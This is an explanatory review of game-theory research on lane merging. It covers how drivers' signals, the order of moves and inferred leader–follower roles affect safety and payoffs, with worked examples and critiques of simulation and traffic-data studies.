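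| Share of merging drivers who can't stop | Lane driver's choice without a message | Lane driver's average payoff without a message | With a truthful message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Go | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 30% | Yield | 0.3 | 2.4 |

When 10% of merging drivers go, the lane driver does best to go every time, although this causes a crash in one encounter in ten. When 30% go, the lane driver does best to yield every time, so both cars wait in 70% of encounters. With a truthful message, the lane driver can yield only when necessary. The merging drivers' average payoff also rises, from −0.1 to 1.3 in the first case and from 1.2 to 1.9 in the second.

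Researchers have had few chances to check such models against real traffic. In *A game theory-based approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, Ali, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out that data are scarce because connected driving is so new.

### Reading a lane driver's signals

In Bitar and colleagues' model, the lane driver may be attentive or distracted, and either cooperative or punitive, but both characteristics are hidden. A punitive driver tailgates a car that merges without permission. Eye contact, gestures and headlight flashes are cheap talk, whereas acceleration is a signal that also changes the payoffs.

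*To Signal or Not to Signal?*, which Bitar (2026) wrote with three colleagues, extends the model and gives the probabilities needed for a worked example. Before seeing any signal, the merging driver believes that 75% of lane drivers are attentive and 60% are cooperative. The lane driver then makes a friendly gesture. Multiplying each initial probability by the chance of seeing that gesture, and dividing by the total of 0.198, gives the new belief:

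| Lane driver | Initial probability | Chance of a friendly gesture | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and cooperative | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.162 | 81.8% |
| Attentive and punitive | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 13.6% |
| Distracted and cooperative | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.00675 | 3.4% |
| Distracted and punitive | 0.10 | 0.0225 | 0.00225 | 1.1% |

The gesture raises the probability that the driver is both attentive and cooperative from 45% to about 82%. If the merging driver saw the lane car slow down instead, that probability would rise only to about 63%, because punitive and distracted drivers also slow down fairly often in this model. Eye contact would reduce the probability of distraction from 25% to about 2%, but wouldn't help distinguish a cooperative driver from a punitive one.

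In the 2024 simulations, the merging driver always makes it clear that they want to merge, and the lane driver then chooses whether to allow or block it. Bitar and colleagues ran the same 30,000 encounters three times, first without readable signals, then with acceleration as the only signal, and then with eye contact and gestures added. Signals significantly increased both drivers' average payoffs. Most of the benefit came from reading acceleration when the drivers knew each other's preferences, such as their comfortable acceleration and minimum gap, and from eye contact and gestures when they didn't.

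When the drivers' preferences were hidden, signals reduced crashes by about 36% but increased near misses by about 17%. Bitar and colleagues suggest that better-informed merging drivers took more small risks while avoiding potentially catastrophic ones. Crashes and near misses were both rare, averaging 12 and 70 respectively in 30,000 encounters.

To make the effects easier to see, the researchers also exaggerated how often drivers are distracted. A quarter of their lane drivers were distracted, whereas they cite a figure of 1% for British drivers seen using a phone in 2021. The simulations can therefore show that signals help self-interested drivers under these assumptions, but not how much signals would help on a real road.

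### Optional signalling

In the 2026 version, the merging driver can either indicate or move across without warning. If the merging driver indicates, the lane driver can allow or block the merge, unless too distracted to respond. The merging driver then joins or waits. If the merging driver moves across without warning, the lane driver cannot block the move in advance. The lane driver can only follow the merging car or tailgate it, or may be too distracted to react for several seconds. The merging driver can continue or back out.

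Each driver's payoff falls with harsh acceleration, short gaps and lost speed, and the merging driver's payoff also falls with waiting. The highest possible payoff is 0, and a crash subtracts 250. Bitar and three co-authors compared three conditions: no signals, signals that the merging driver always sends, and optional signals. The lane driver signals back in the last two.

Each condition consisted of ten runs of 30,000 encounters, and all three used the same random starting conditions. The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, one in which the drivers know each other's preferences and one in which they don't. In the second version, each driver assumes that the other has the same preferences. Attention and cooperativeness are uncertain in both versions. A near miss is a time gap between the cars of less than half a second.

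| | No signals | Mandatory signals | Optional signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferences known** | | | |
| Near misses | 0.44% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| Crashes | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Merging car's average payoff | −0.511 | −0.492 | −0.403 |
| Lane car's average payoff | −0.751 | −0.724 | −0.758 |
| **Preferences hidden** | | | |
| Near misses | 0.63% | 0.43% | 0.19% |
| Crashes | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
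| Merging car's average payoff | −0.761 | −0.654 | −0.435 |
| Lane car's average payoff | −1.059 | −0.952 | −0.809 |

Mandatory signals improved safety and both drivers' payoffs, whether or not preferences were known. Near misses fell even when preferences were hidden, whereas they had risen in the 2024 simulations. The earlier increase may therefore have depended on details of the model, such as whether it includes an extra step that gives the drivers more time to react.

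Optional signals helped the merging driver most. When preferences were hidden, they helped the lane driver too, partly because there were fewer crashes. When preferences were known, there were no crashes to prevent, and the lane driver did slightly worse than with no signals. The table gives this loss as about 1%. (The paper's text puts it at 4.8%, which is close to the loss compared with *mandatory* signals.)

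Signals also partly made up for not knowing the other driver's preferences. Without signals, the drivers' combined payoff was about 44% worse when preferences were hidden than when they were known. The difference was 32% with mandatory signals and about 7% with optional ones. The researchers advise caution about this trend because they didn't test how sensitive it was to the settings they chose.

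The optional condition lets the merging driver both stay silent and move first, so the last column doesn't by itself show that drivers are safer when they can hide their intentions. With mandatory signals, the lane driver decides whether to allow or block the merge before the merging driver moves. A driver who merges without warning takes that decision away by moving first, much like a Stackelberg leader.

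The researchers attribute much of the merging driver's gain to moving first. With mandatory signals and hidden preferences, the cars crashed in 115 encounters where the lane driver tried to block the merge. None of the corresponding encounters with optional signals ended in a crash. In 87 of them, the lane driver would instead have allowed the merge, which the researchers interpret as a response to the merging driver's aggressive first move. If so, the change in move order prevented these crashes, and hiding the intention was only a way to move first.

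To separate the two effects, the researchers would need further conditions. In one, the merging driver would move first but always indicate. In another, the merging driver could stay silent, but the lane driver could still block the merge. If most of the benefit remained in the first condition and disappeared in the second, it would come from the order of moves.

Another apparent improvement with optional signals is that the share of encounters in which the merging driver joined despite being blocked fell to zero. This is partly because the paper counts every merge made without warning as one the lane driver allowed, whatever that driver wanted.

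Merging drivers indicated in 38% of encounters, because moving across without warning can go badly. Those who moved across without warning and then had to back out had an average payoff about 2.6 times worse than those who indicated and then waited.

### Sharing information about driving attitudes

Connected cars could also share how aggressively they intend to drive. Liu, Masoud and Zhu, in *Impact of Sharing Driving Attitude Information*, test whether this would help, using a Stackelberg lane-change game. The car changing lanes leads, and the car behind it in the target lane follows. Each car has an aggressiveness score $q$ from −3 to 3, which determines how much it values keeping the space ahead of it compared with keeping a safe gap:

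$$\beta(q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q}}.$$

The weight on space, $\beta$, is about 0.05 for the most cautious car and 0.95 for the most aggressive. Aggressive cars also accept a time gap of 1 second instead of 3 and move sideways faster.

Liu and colleagues compare five cases. In one, each car knows the other's score. In two others, only the car behind knows the other's score, and the lane changer assumes the car behind is either as aggressive or as cautious as possible. In the last two, only the lane changer knows the other's score, and the car behind makes one of the same two assumptions about the lane changer. Each car solves the game using what it believes and keeps replanning as it drives.

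The researchers simulated all 49 combinations of scores from −3 to 3 in each case. The lane changer started at 60 kilometres per hour and moved into a lane travelling at either 40 or 80. They estimated fuel use from acceleration and discomfort from sudden changes in acceleration. The table shows which case gave the best combined result for the two cars:

| Measure | Moving to a slower lane | Moving to a faster lane |
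|---|---|---|
| Fuel use | Lane changer assumes an aggressive car behind | Car behind assumes a cautious lane changer |
| Discomfort | Lane changer assumes an aggressive car behind | Car behind assumes a cautious lane changer |
| Minimum gap | Lane changer assumes an aggressive car behind | Lane changer assumes an aggressive car behind |
| Completed lane changes | Lane changer assumes a cautious car behind | Lane changer assumes a cautious car behind |

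Full mutual knowledge was never the best case on any measure, and it gave the highest combined fuel use when the car moved to a slower lane.

This doesn't mean that knowing less makes drivers better at changing lanes. A driver who expects the car behind to be aggressive often stays put, which avoids close gaps but leaves the driver in the original lane. Staying put also saved fuel in the move to a slower lane. In the move to a faster lane, however, the two cars used the most fuel under this assumption, which Liu and colleagues suggest may result from failed attempts to change lanes. The cases with the lowest combined fuel use also had the fewest completed lane changes. In the move to a slower lane, only the case where the lane changer assumed an aggressive car behind differed significantly from the rest, so the extra fuel use with full knowledge was not a clear disadvantage compared with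 the other three cases.

The four measures also differ from the payoffs that the cars maximise, which combine safety, space and comfort. A car that learns more about its rival may get a higher payoff while using more fuel. The uninformed cars hold extreme beliefs and never revise them, so the study compares knowledge with a fixed, mistaken belief. A driver like Bitar's, who starts with reasonable probabilities and updates them, might lead to a different result.

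### When would a self-interested driver signal truthfully?

The models so far mostly assume that signals are honest. In Siebinga and colleagues' model, drivers reveal their plans by following them, so they cannot bluff. The lane drivers in both Bitar papers send signals with fixed probabilities that depend on their character, so a driver can send a misleading signal by chance but cannot choose to deceive. The simulations show that both drivers can benefit when signals are usually accurate, but not that a driver would choose to send accurate ones.

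In the merge table, drivers have reason to signal truthfully what they have decided to do. A lane driver who has decided to yield gets 1 if the merging car goes and 0 if it waits, so the driver benefits from flashing the headlights and being believed. A lane driver who has decided to go would get −10 if a false flash led the merging driver to go too. A merging driver who has decided to wait gets 1 if the lane car goes, but 0 if a false indicator signal makes it yield.

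Cheap talk can settle who goes first if only one driver speaks or both agree on the order. If both announce that they are going, they may both be sincere, but the conflict remains.

Drivers have less reason to be truthful about their circumstances or character. In the earlier example, some merging drivers couldn't stop and sent a message saying so. If the lane driver believes the message, a merging driver who could stop gets 4 by sending it too, instead of 1 by waiting. Every merging driver then has a reason to send it, so the lane driver learns nothing from it and goes back to the original probabilities. Because drivers might misreport, Qin and colleagues recommend modelling junctions as games with incomplete information.

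A cautious driver who wants to keep the space ahead also has a reason to hide their caution and seem aggressive. In a simplified version of Liu and colleagues' model without safety limits, a lane changer always moves in front of a cautious driver if the lane changer is the more aggressive of the two.

Even eye contact can leave a driver worse off. Suppose that 25% of lane drivers are distracted and won't yield, while attentive drivers will yield to a car that is already moving across. With the payoffs in the merge table, going is worth $0.75\times4-0.25\times10=0.5$ to the merging driver and waiting is worth 1, so the merging driver waits. After eye contact, the probability that the lane driver is distracted falls to about 2%. Going is now worth about 3.7, so the merging driver goes, and the lane driver gets 1 instead of 3. An attentive lane driver who wants to go first therefore does better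 to look away. In the 2026 simulations, attentive drivers make eye contact 90% of the time without considering this disadvantage. The paper suggests feigned inattention as a subject for future work.

The researchers distinguish between withholding a signal and sending a false one. The merging driver in their model can withhold a signal by not indicating, but can't send a false one. They consider deliberate deception especially problematic for automated cars, which people expect to meet strict standards of safety and transparency. A rule against false signals would make cheap talk more reliable, but it would be hard to enforce for signals as ambiguous as a glance.

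Signals are also more believable when they are riskier to fake. Starting to move across is more convincing than only indicating because the driver takes a risk by moving, and the poor payoffs of drivers who backed out show that a failed bluff can hurt the bluffer. The most convincing signal, crossing the line with no room to brake, is therefore also the most dangerous one to send to someone who isn't looking.

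Connected cars could instead back their claims with payments. *Pay to change lanes* (2019) proposes that vehicles broadcast their payoffs by radio and buy the right of way or compensate others for letting them in. In the merge table, going first instead of second raises the merging driver's payoff by 3 and lowers the lane driver's by 2. If the merging driver pays 2.5 to go first, the payoffs become 1.5 and 3.5, so both do better than if the lane car had gone first. A merging driver who would gain only 1 by going first has no reason to pay 2.5, so a driver who offers that much shows that the need is real.

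Even with payment, the lane driver can overstate the cost of yielding, claiming 2.9 in the hope of a higher price. If the lane driver asks for 3.5 instead, the merging driver refuses, and both drivers lose an exchange that would have benefited them.

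## What order of moves does human driving show, and can a car infer it?

Most of the comparisons so far tested games against simulated drivers, who often followed one of the models under test. Recordings of real traffic show when each car changed speed, but not what its driver knew or intended. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li and colleagues use the timing of these speed changes to look for the orders of moves that the games assume.

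### Which car changes speed first?

Li and colleagues extracted 11,879 interactions from six public datasets covering motorways, city streets, junctions and roundabouts. In just over half, one car followed another in the same lane. About 28% were merges, and the rest involved cars whose paths crossed or converged from different directions. The median interaction lasted between 2.2 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the dataset.

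The researchers kept an encounter only if at least one car departed from its initial speed by much more than it usually did when no other car was involved. The data would therefore exclude two drivers who settled the order with a wave and held their speeds.

To find when a driver began to adjust, the researchers compared the car's speed with a reference speed, the speed it would have if it followed the road and slowed only for things like bends and stop lines. A change begins when the two speeds differ by more than 0.3 metres per second and stay that far apart for at least 400 milliseconds. An interaction is concurrent if both cars' changes begin within 400 milliseconds of each other, sequential if they begin further apart, and one-sided if only one car changes speed.

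The merges divide as follows:

| Dataset | Merges | Concurrent | Sequential | Stable order, as a share of sequential merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 225 | 59% | 37% | 87% |
| highD (German motorways) | 63 | 44% | 48% | 97% |
| inD (German junctions) | 92 | 54% | 45% | 81% |
| rounD (German roundabouts) | 258 | 51% | 45% | 96% |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1,996 | 52% | 41% | 81% |
| nuPlan | 662 | 58% | 34% | 92% |

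Concurrent changes made up 34% to 59% of events, depending on the dataset and type of interaction, and sequential changes made up 34% to 55%. Concurrent changes were more common than sequential ones in 12 of the 17 combinations of dataset and type. The German motorway merges were an exception, with 30 sequential changes and 28 concurrent ones. One-sided changes never exceeded about 13% of events.

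Li and colleagues then found that the order of changes was stable in 80% to 100% of sequential interactions, which they take as support for leader–follower models. The 100% figure comes from a category with only 12 interactions. The definition of stability is also lenient, because an order counts as stable if it reverses no more than once. An encounter of two or three seconds leaves little time for two reversals, since each change must last 400 milliseconds to register.

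### Does changing speed together mean choosing together?

Li and colleagues treat concurrent changes as support for simultaneous-move models. The support is weak, partly because one driver's change can be a response to another's and still fall within the 400-millisecond tolerance. Suppose the first driver slows at 0.5 metres per second squared. The method dates the change to when the car's speed has dropped by 0.3 metres per second, which is 0.6 seconds after the driver began. The second driver sees the car slowing and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, 0.8 seconds after the first driver began. The second car's speed takes only 0.1 seconds to drop by the same amount, so its change is dated to 0.9 seconds. The two changes are 0.3 seconds apart and count as concurrent, although the second driver was responding to the first.

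Two drivers may also change speed together because both are responding to something else. The reference speed accounts for the shape of the road but not for a third car braking ahead. If two cars in the same lane slow for a queue, the data show a concurrent interaction, even if neither driver was thinking about the other. This matters most for car-following, which makes up more than half the sample.

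A more basic difficulty is that the games don't predict these timings. The planner of Sadigh and colleagues uses a Stackelberg game, but the changes can be concurrent, because the follower knows the leader's whole plan and can start braking when the leader starts to move across. In the earlier feedback example, the drivers choose simultaneously at every step, but the lane driver brakes half a second after the merging driver acts, because the result isn't visible until then.

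The method can also miss a leader's move because it measures only speed. A merging driver who steers towards the line at a steady speed has moved first, but the first recorded change is the lane driver's braking. A lane driver who commits to going first may just hold their speed. If the merging driver then brakes, the data show a one-sided interaction in which only the driver who gave way acted.

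Li and colleagues acknowledge that timing alone doesn't establish how drivers decided, what information they had, what they valued or whether they were in equilibrium. Their measurements are better evidence against a universal order of moves. The balance between concurrent and sequential changes varies even between merges in different datasets, so the geometry of an encounter doesn't determine the timing. An engineer who assigns a leader to every merge assumes a regularity that these recordings don't show.

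### What the 41% response figure counts

The same study measures how often one car's change led to a response from the other, and reports an average of 41% across the six datasets. The calculation leaves out every case in which the second car did not respond, so the figure is not the share of drivers who respond to another car.

For each direction, from one car to the other, Li and colleagues check whether the second car makes a new speed change within two seconds of the first car's. They also identify cases in which the second car had already begun to change. The response figure is

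$$\frac{\text{responded}}{\text{responded}+\text{had already changed}}.$$

Suppose that in 100 cases, 20 cars responded, 30 had already changed and 50 did nothing. The figure would be 40%, or 20 of the 50 cars that responded or had already changed, although only 20% of all the cars responded. It would still be 40% if 500 cars had done nothing.

The 41% figure may also have a ceiling of about 50%. If car A slows and car B responds, the direction from A to B counts as a response, but the direction from B to A does not, because A had already changed. Counting both directions gives 50%, even though the only car that could respond did so. The paper's description of its method suggests that it tests both directions, while its results section describes only the direction from the car that changed first. If it tests only that direction, it is hard to see how so many of the other cars could have changed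 already. Either way, the 41% figure is a poor measure of how readily drivers respond to each other.

About 64% of the responses came within 400 milliseconds, which is also the window for counting two changes as concurrent. Some of these responses may be quick reactions, and others may be changes the second driver was about to make anyway. Li and colleagues' study gives no way to tell them apart. If they are reactions, many interactions counted as concurrent had a first mover.

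### Pairs of people merging in a simulator

Researchers using traffic recordings can't control how an encounter begins. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, avoided this problem by having two people drive in the same simulated merge. Nine pairs took part, and each driver watched both cars from above. The drivers sat behind curtains and wore noise-cancelling headphones, so they could communicate only through the cars' motion.

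Two roads joined at a single point. Each trial began in a 50-metre tunnel, where the participants could see both cars but not control them. They then had another 50 metres to accelerate or brake before the roads met. Steering was automatic and neither car had right of way. The experimenters asked the participants to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. They had to wait 20 seconds after a crash.

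The pairs drove 990 trials under 11 starting conditions, all of which would have led to a collision if both cars had kept their speed. Either both cars started at 10 metres per second, or one started at 9.6 and the other at 10.4. One car would have reached the merge point up to 4 metres ahead of the other.

A driver was more likely to merge first if their car was on course to arrive ahead, and less likely if it was the faster car. The second result is less odd given that a slower car due to arrive at the same time as a faster one must already be closer to the merge point. At the speeds in this experiment, the slower car would be nearly 4 metres closer when the drivers took control, and it usually went first.

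Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, concludes that who merges first depends mostly on the cars' starting positions and speeds, rather than on differences between drivers. This supports rules that give the lead to the nearer car, like the one in Li and colleagues' junction model. But the participants were young volunteers who were given the same instructions, so drivers on the road may differ more.

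Individual differences mattered more for which driver adjusted. In one pair, the driver labelled "left" made most of the speed changes while the other barely reacted. The left driver usually braked and went second, but sometimes accelerated and went first. The driver who responds is therefore not always the one who gives way. A Stackelberg model with more than two actions can represent this distinction, which is lost if "leader" just means whoever goes first.

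The participants also held a roughly constant acceleration and changed it only at a few distinct moments. This gives the other driver time to see a choice and respond to it, as in a Stackelberg game. But either driver may be the next to change, and the experiment has no single moment when both must choose.

A coupled simulator could also test whether a driver is responding to the other car's latest move or acting on an earlier decision, which the traffic recordings leave open. The experimenters could delay one driver's view of the other car by half a second. A driver responding to the latest move should then brake about half a second later than usual, while one acting on an earlier decision would brake at the usual time.

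### Testing the communication model on the same pairs

The simulator trials first compared human drivers with the communication model described earlier, in which drivers keep to a plan until the risk of a collision feels too high. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) simulated the same 990 trials with an improved version of the model.

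In the new version, a driver becomes less certain about the other car if it has recently behaved inconsistently, which corrects the flaw in the original belief update. The simulated drivers also misjudge the other car's speed slightly, so they no longer behave the same way every time. Their risk thresholds depend on the cars' relative position and speed, which gives the driver behind more reason to act.

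The model produced 29 collisions and the human pairs 28, about 3% of trials in each case. In the trials without a collision, the average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres for the model and 4.5 metres for people. The model also reproduced the effect of starting position on who merged first, the stepwise changes in acceleration and the uneven contributions within some pairs. It reproduces the uneven contributions by giving the more passive driver a higher risk threshold, such as 0.63 for the right driver in the pair above and 0.49 for the left.

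The model fit less well in other respects. Its gaps were only weakly related to those of the same pair in the same condition. A larger difference in starting speeds had opposite effects on the size of people's speed changes and the model's. In one condition, a simulated driver stopped completely in 2 of 10 trials, which no human driver did. This driver had started to accelerate, then changed strategy and braked. By then, the other driver was already braking in response to the acceleration, so both cars were slowing down. People had similar misunderstandings, but theirs ended in a smaller change of speed or in a crash.

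Siebinga and colleagues chose each driver's thresholds to match how much that person's speed had changed one second after leaving the tunnel. They didn't fit the thresholds directly to the gap or to who merged first, so the match on those measures is some evidence for the model. But they used the same trials for fitting and comparison, adjusted several other settings by hand to reflect the human data, and held out no pairs to test whether the model could predict new drivers.

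The study shows that a model without a leader, an equilibrium or knowledge of the other driver's reward can reproduce much of how people merge in a simple setting. The paper also suggests that the model's mechanisms probably correspond to those in human drivers, because it matches their behaviour in several ways at once. That goes further than the evidence. The researchers did not fit a game to the same trials, so a feedback game with noisy drivers might match the behaviour equally well, and the study doesn't rule out that drivers have a leader in mind.

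### How often do road users signal?

Siebinga's participants could signal only by moving. People on real roads have other ways to signal, but Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) found in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* that drivers seldom use them with pedestrians. Observers watched 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. No driver used the horn, and only two flashed their headlights. Of the 475 drivers whose hand movements the observers could record, 19 (4%) gestured.

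Speed changes were far more common. At a zebra crossing in Munich, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian. In Leeds and Athens, about half of the pedestrians questioned afterwards said they had not used any information from the driver in deciding to cross.

These results support models in which motion carries most of the information, but they apply only partly to two cars merging. The published counts of vehicle signals cover horns and headlights but not indicators, the usual signal for a lane change. The observers also dropped eye contact from their checklist because they couldn't judge it reliably, but in the questionnaire 27% of pedestrians said they had used it to show they meant to cross.

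Lee and colleagues add that explicit signals may be more common on slower roads, at short distances and when both sides are waiting for each other. They avoided the rush hour, and most of their sites had a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. Signals could therefore be rare overall but still matter in a deadlock, when motion gives drivers the least information.

### Estimating who leads during an encounter

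An automated car doesn't need to know the typical order of moves if it can work out each driver's role as the encounter develops. Li and colleagues' junction model assigns the roles in advance using right-of-way rules. But in heavy traffic near the end of a slip road, some drivers let a merging car in and others don't, so a fixed rule would often be wrong.

In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore treat each pair's roles as unknown. Their automated car predicts how another driver would behave as leader and as follower, compares both predictions with the observed motion, and updates its belief about the driver's role. The update works like the equilibrium inference described earlier, with the two roles in place of the candidate equilibria.

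Suppose the lane car in the merge is travelling at 20 metres per second. A leader would hold that speed, while a follower would brake at 1 metre per second squared and slow to 19.5 after half a second. The merging car observes 19.6. If the prediction errors have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, this speed is about 2.3 times as likely from a follower as from a leader. The probability that the lane driver is a follower then rises from 50% to 70%. If the observation half a second later also favours the follower by 2.3 to 1, the probability rises to 84%.

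With the payoffs in the merge table, the merging car should go only if the chance that the lane car also goes is below about 27%. That chance is 30% after the first observation, so the merging car waits, but it falls to 16% after the second, so the merging car goes.

In these models, "leader" and "follower" stand for an intention to proceed or to yield. They don't describe who chose first, as they would in a standard Stackelberg game, because the follower uses the cautious max–min strategy and doesn't see the leader's current action. Believing that the lane driver is a follower helps predict that they will make room, but it isn't evidence that they saw the merging car commit and then responded.

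A driver may also slow down for other reasons, such as caution or an approaching exit. The method has only two roles to choose from, so it will still count the braking as a sign of yielding. Liu and colleagues say that personality, mood and driving style all affect whether someone yields, and in their model the role has to represent all of these. The reason for the braking may not affect whether the car can merge safely in the next few seconds, but it matters more if the car then speeds up on the assumption that the driver will keep making room.

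### Testing role estimates in a forced merge

In Liu and colleagues' system, the merging car chooses among 162 paths, which differ in when it starts to change lanes and whether it abandons the change partway. For each car in the target lane, it considers 81 patterns of acceleration. It looks for a high-reward path that keeps the probability of an unsafe outcome below a set limit, given its current belief about the roles. If a driver who seemed to be yielding starts to close the gap, the belief shifts and the car can return to its own lane.

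Liu and colleagues tested the system against simulated drivers, some of whom followed the leader–follower game and others a standard car-following model. In tests using recorded traffic from US Highway 101, the merging car completed 97.5% of its merges safely.

This is the only role-inference test discussed here that uses human driving data, but the recorded cars followed their original paths whatever the automated car did. The test shows that the system can usually find a safe way into traffic that moves realistically. It can't show that a driver whom the system labels a follower would have made room. The recordings also don't include the drivers' true roles, so a safe merge doesn't confirm that the system estimated them correctly.

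In *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2023), Khan and Fridovich-Keil also use the observed behaviour of two agents to estimate which one is leading. Their filter compares the motion with solutions of a Stackelberg game in which either agent might lead, so it comes closer to inferring the order of moves itself. In simulated driving, its estimates agreed with right-of-way conventions. They did not test it on human drivers.

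All these methods depend on good predictions for each role. If both predictions are poor, the car shifts its belief towards the role whose prediction is less wrong, and can become very confident in it. Siebinga checked a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning against recordings from German motorways and found that it generalised poorly to real driving. He also found that people in similar situations differ both in which manoeuvre they choose and in how they carry it out. One predicted path for each role therefore describes only a narrow range of what leaders and followers do.

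### Persuading the other driver to change roles

Drivers can change their minds during an encounter, but most role-estimation methods assume that the other driver's role stays the same. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) lets the role change. Its simulated human driver forms a belief about whether the automated car is leading and tends to take the opposite role. If the automated car behaves like a leader, a human who had meant to go first may decide to follow.

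The planner uses this to influence the human. It predicts how the human would behave in each role over the next part of the plan, what they would conclude from the automated car's motion, how likely they would then be to switch roles, and what they would do afterwards. There are four possible sequences, since the human can be in either of two roles before the possible switch and either of two after it. The planner chooses the path with the highest average reward among those with at least a 98% chance of keeping a safe distance.

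He and colleagues tested the persuasive planner at a simulated junction where the first car to reach the entrance had right of way. Both cars started about 20 metres from the crossing point at about 4 metres per second, with some variation in the human's position and speed. When both cars used the ordinary leader–follower model and the human started as leader, the human arrived first in all 1,000 runs. With the persuasive planner, the automated car arrived first in 87.8% of runs.

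The result depends heavily on the human's willingness to switch roles, as modeled by the automated car. In the table, 1 means the human always takes the role that seems to fit, and 0.3 means they have a 30% chance of doing so at each opportunity.

| Human starts as | Actual willingness to switch | Willingness assumed by the automated car | Automated car arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 1 | 87.8% |
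| Leader | 0.3 | 1 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Follower | 1 | 1 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1 | 0.95 | 38.9% |

Lowering the assumed willingness from 0.98 to 0.95 stops the car from persuading leaders. He and colleagues connect this to the safety requirement. With an assumed 5% chance that the human won't switch, a plan that relies on the switch exceeds the permitted 2% risk.

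The planner therefore works only when it assumes the human is almost certain to cooperate, and in the simulation it benefits from overestimating that probability. A car that assumed a probability of 1 when the true value was 0.3 still arrived first in 78% of runs, while a car that assumed 0.95 when the true value was 1 never did. Overconfidence did no harm in these runs, since none ended in a collision or broke the safety distance. It could do harm on the road, where a driver who doesn't switch may also be slower to brake than the simulated human.

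Each time the automated car replans, it also makes the simplifying assumption that the human has no opinion yet about which car is leading, even if the human has been watching the car for several seconds. A real driver who has just seen the car hesitate would be harder to convince that it will go first.

He and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. A useful test would have to distinguish drivers who were persuaded to yield from those who were forced to, since both produce the same arrival order. A driver who brakes because the automated car seems likely to go first has changed roles in the way the model describes. A driver who brakes at the last moment to avoid a crash may still have meant to go first. The timing and harshness of the braking would help to tell these cases apart, as would asking the drivers.
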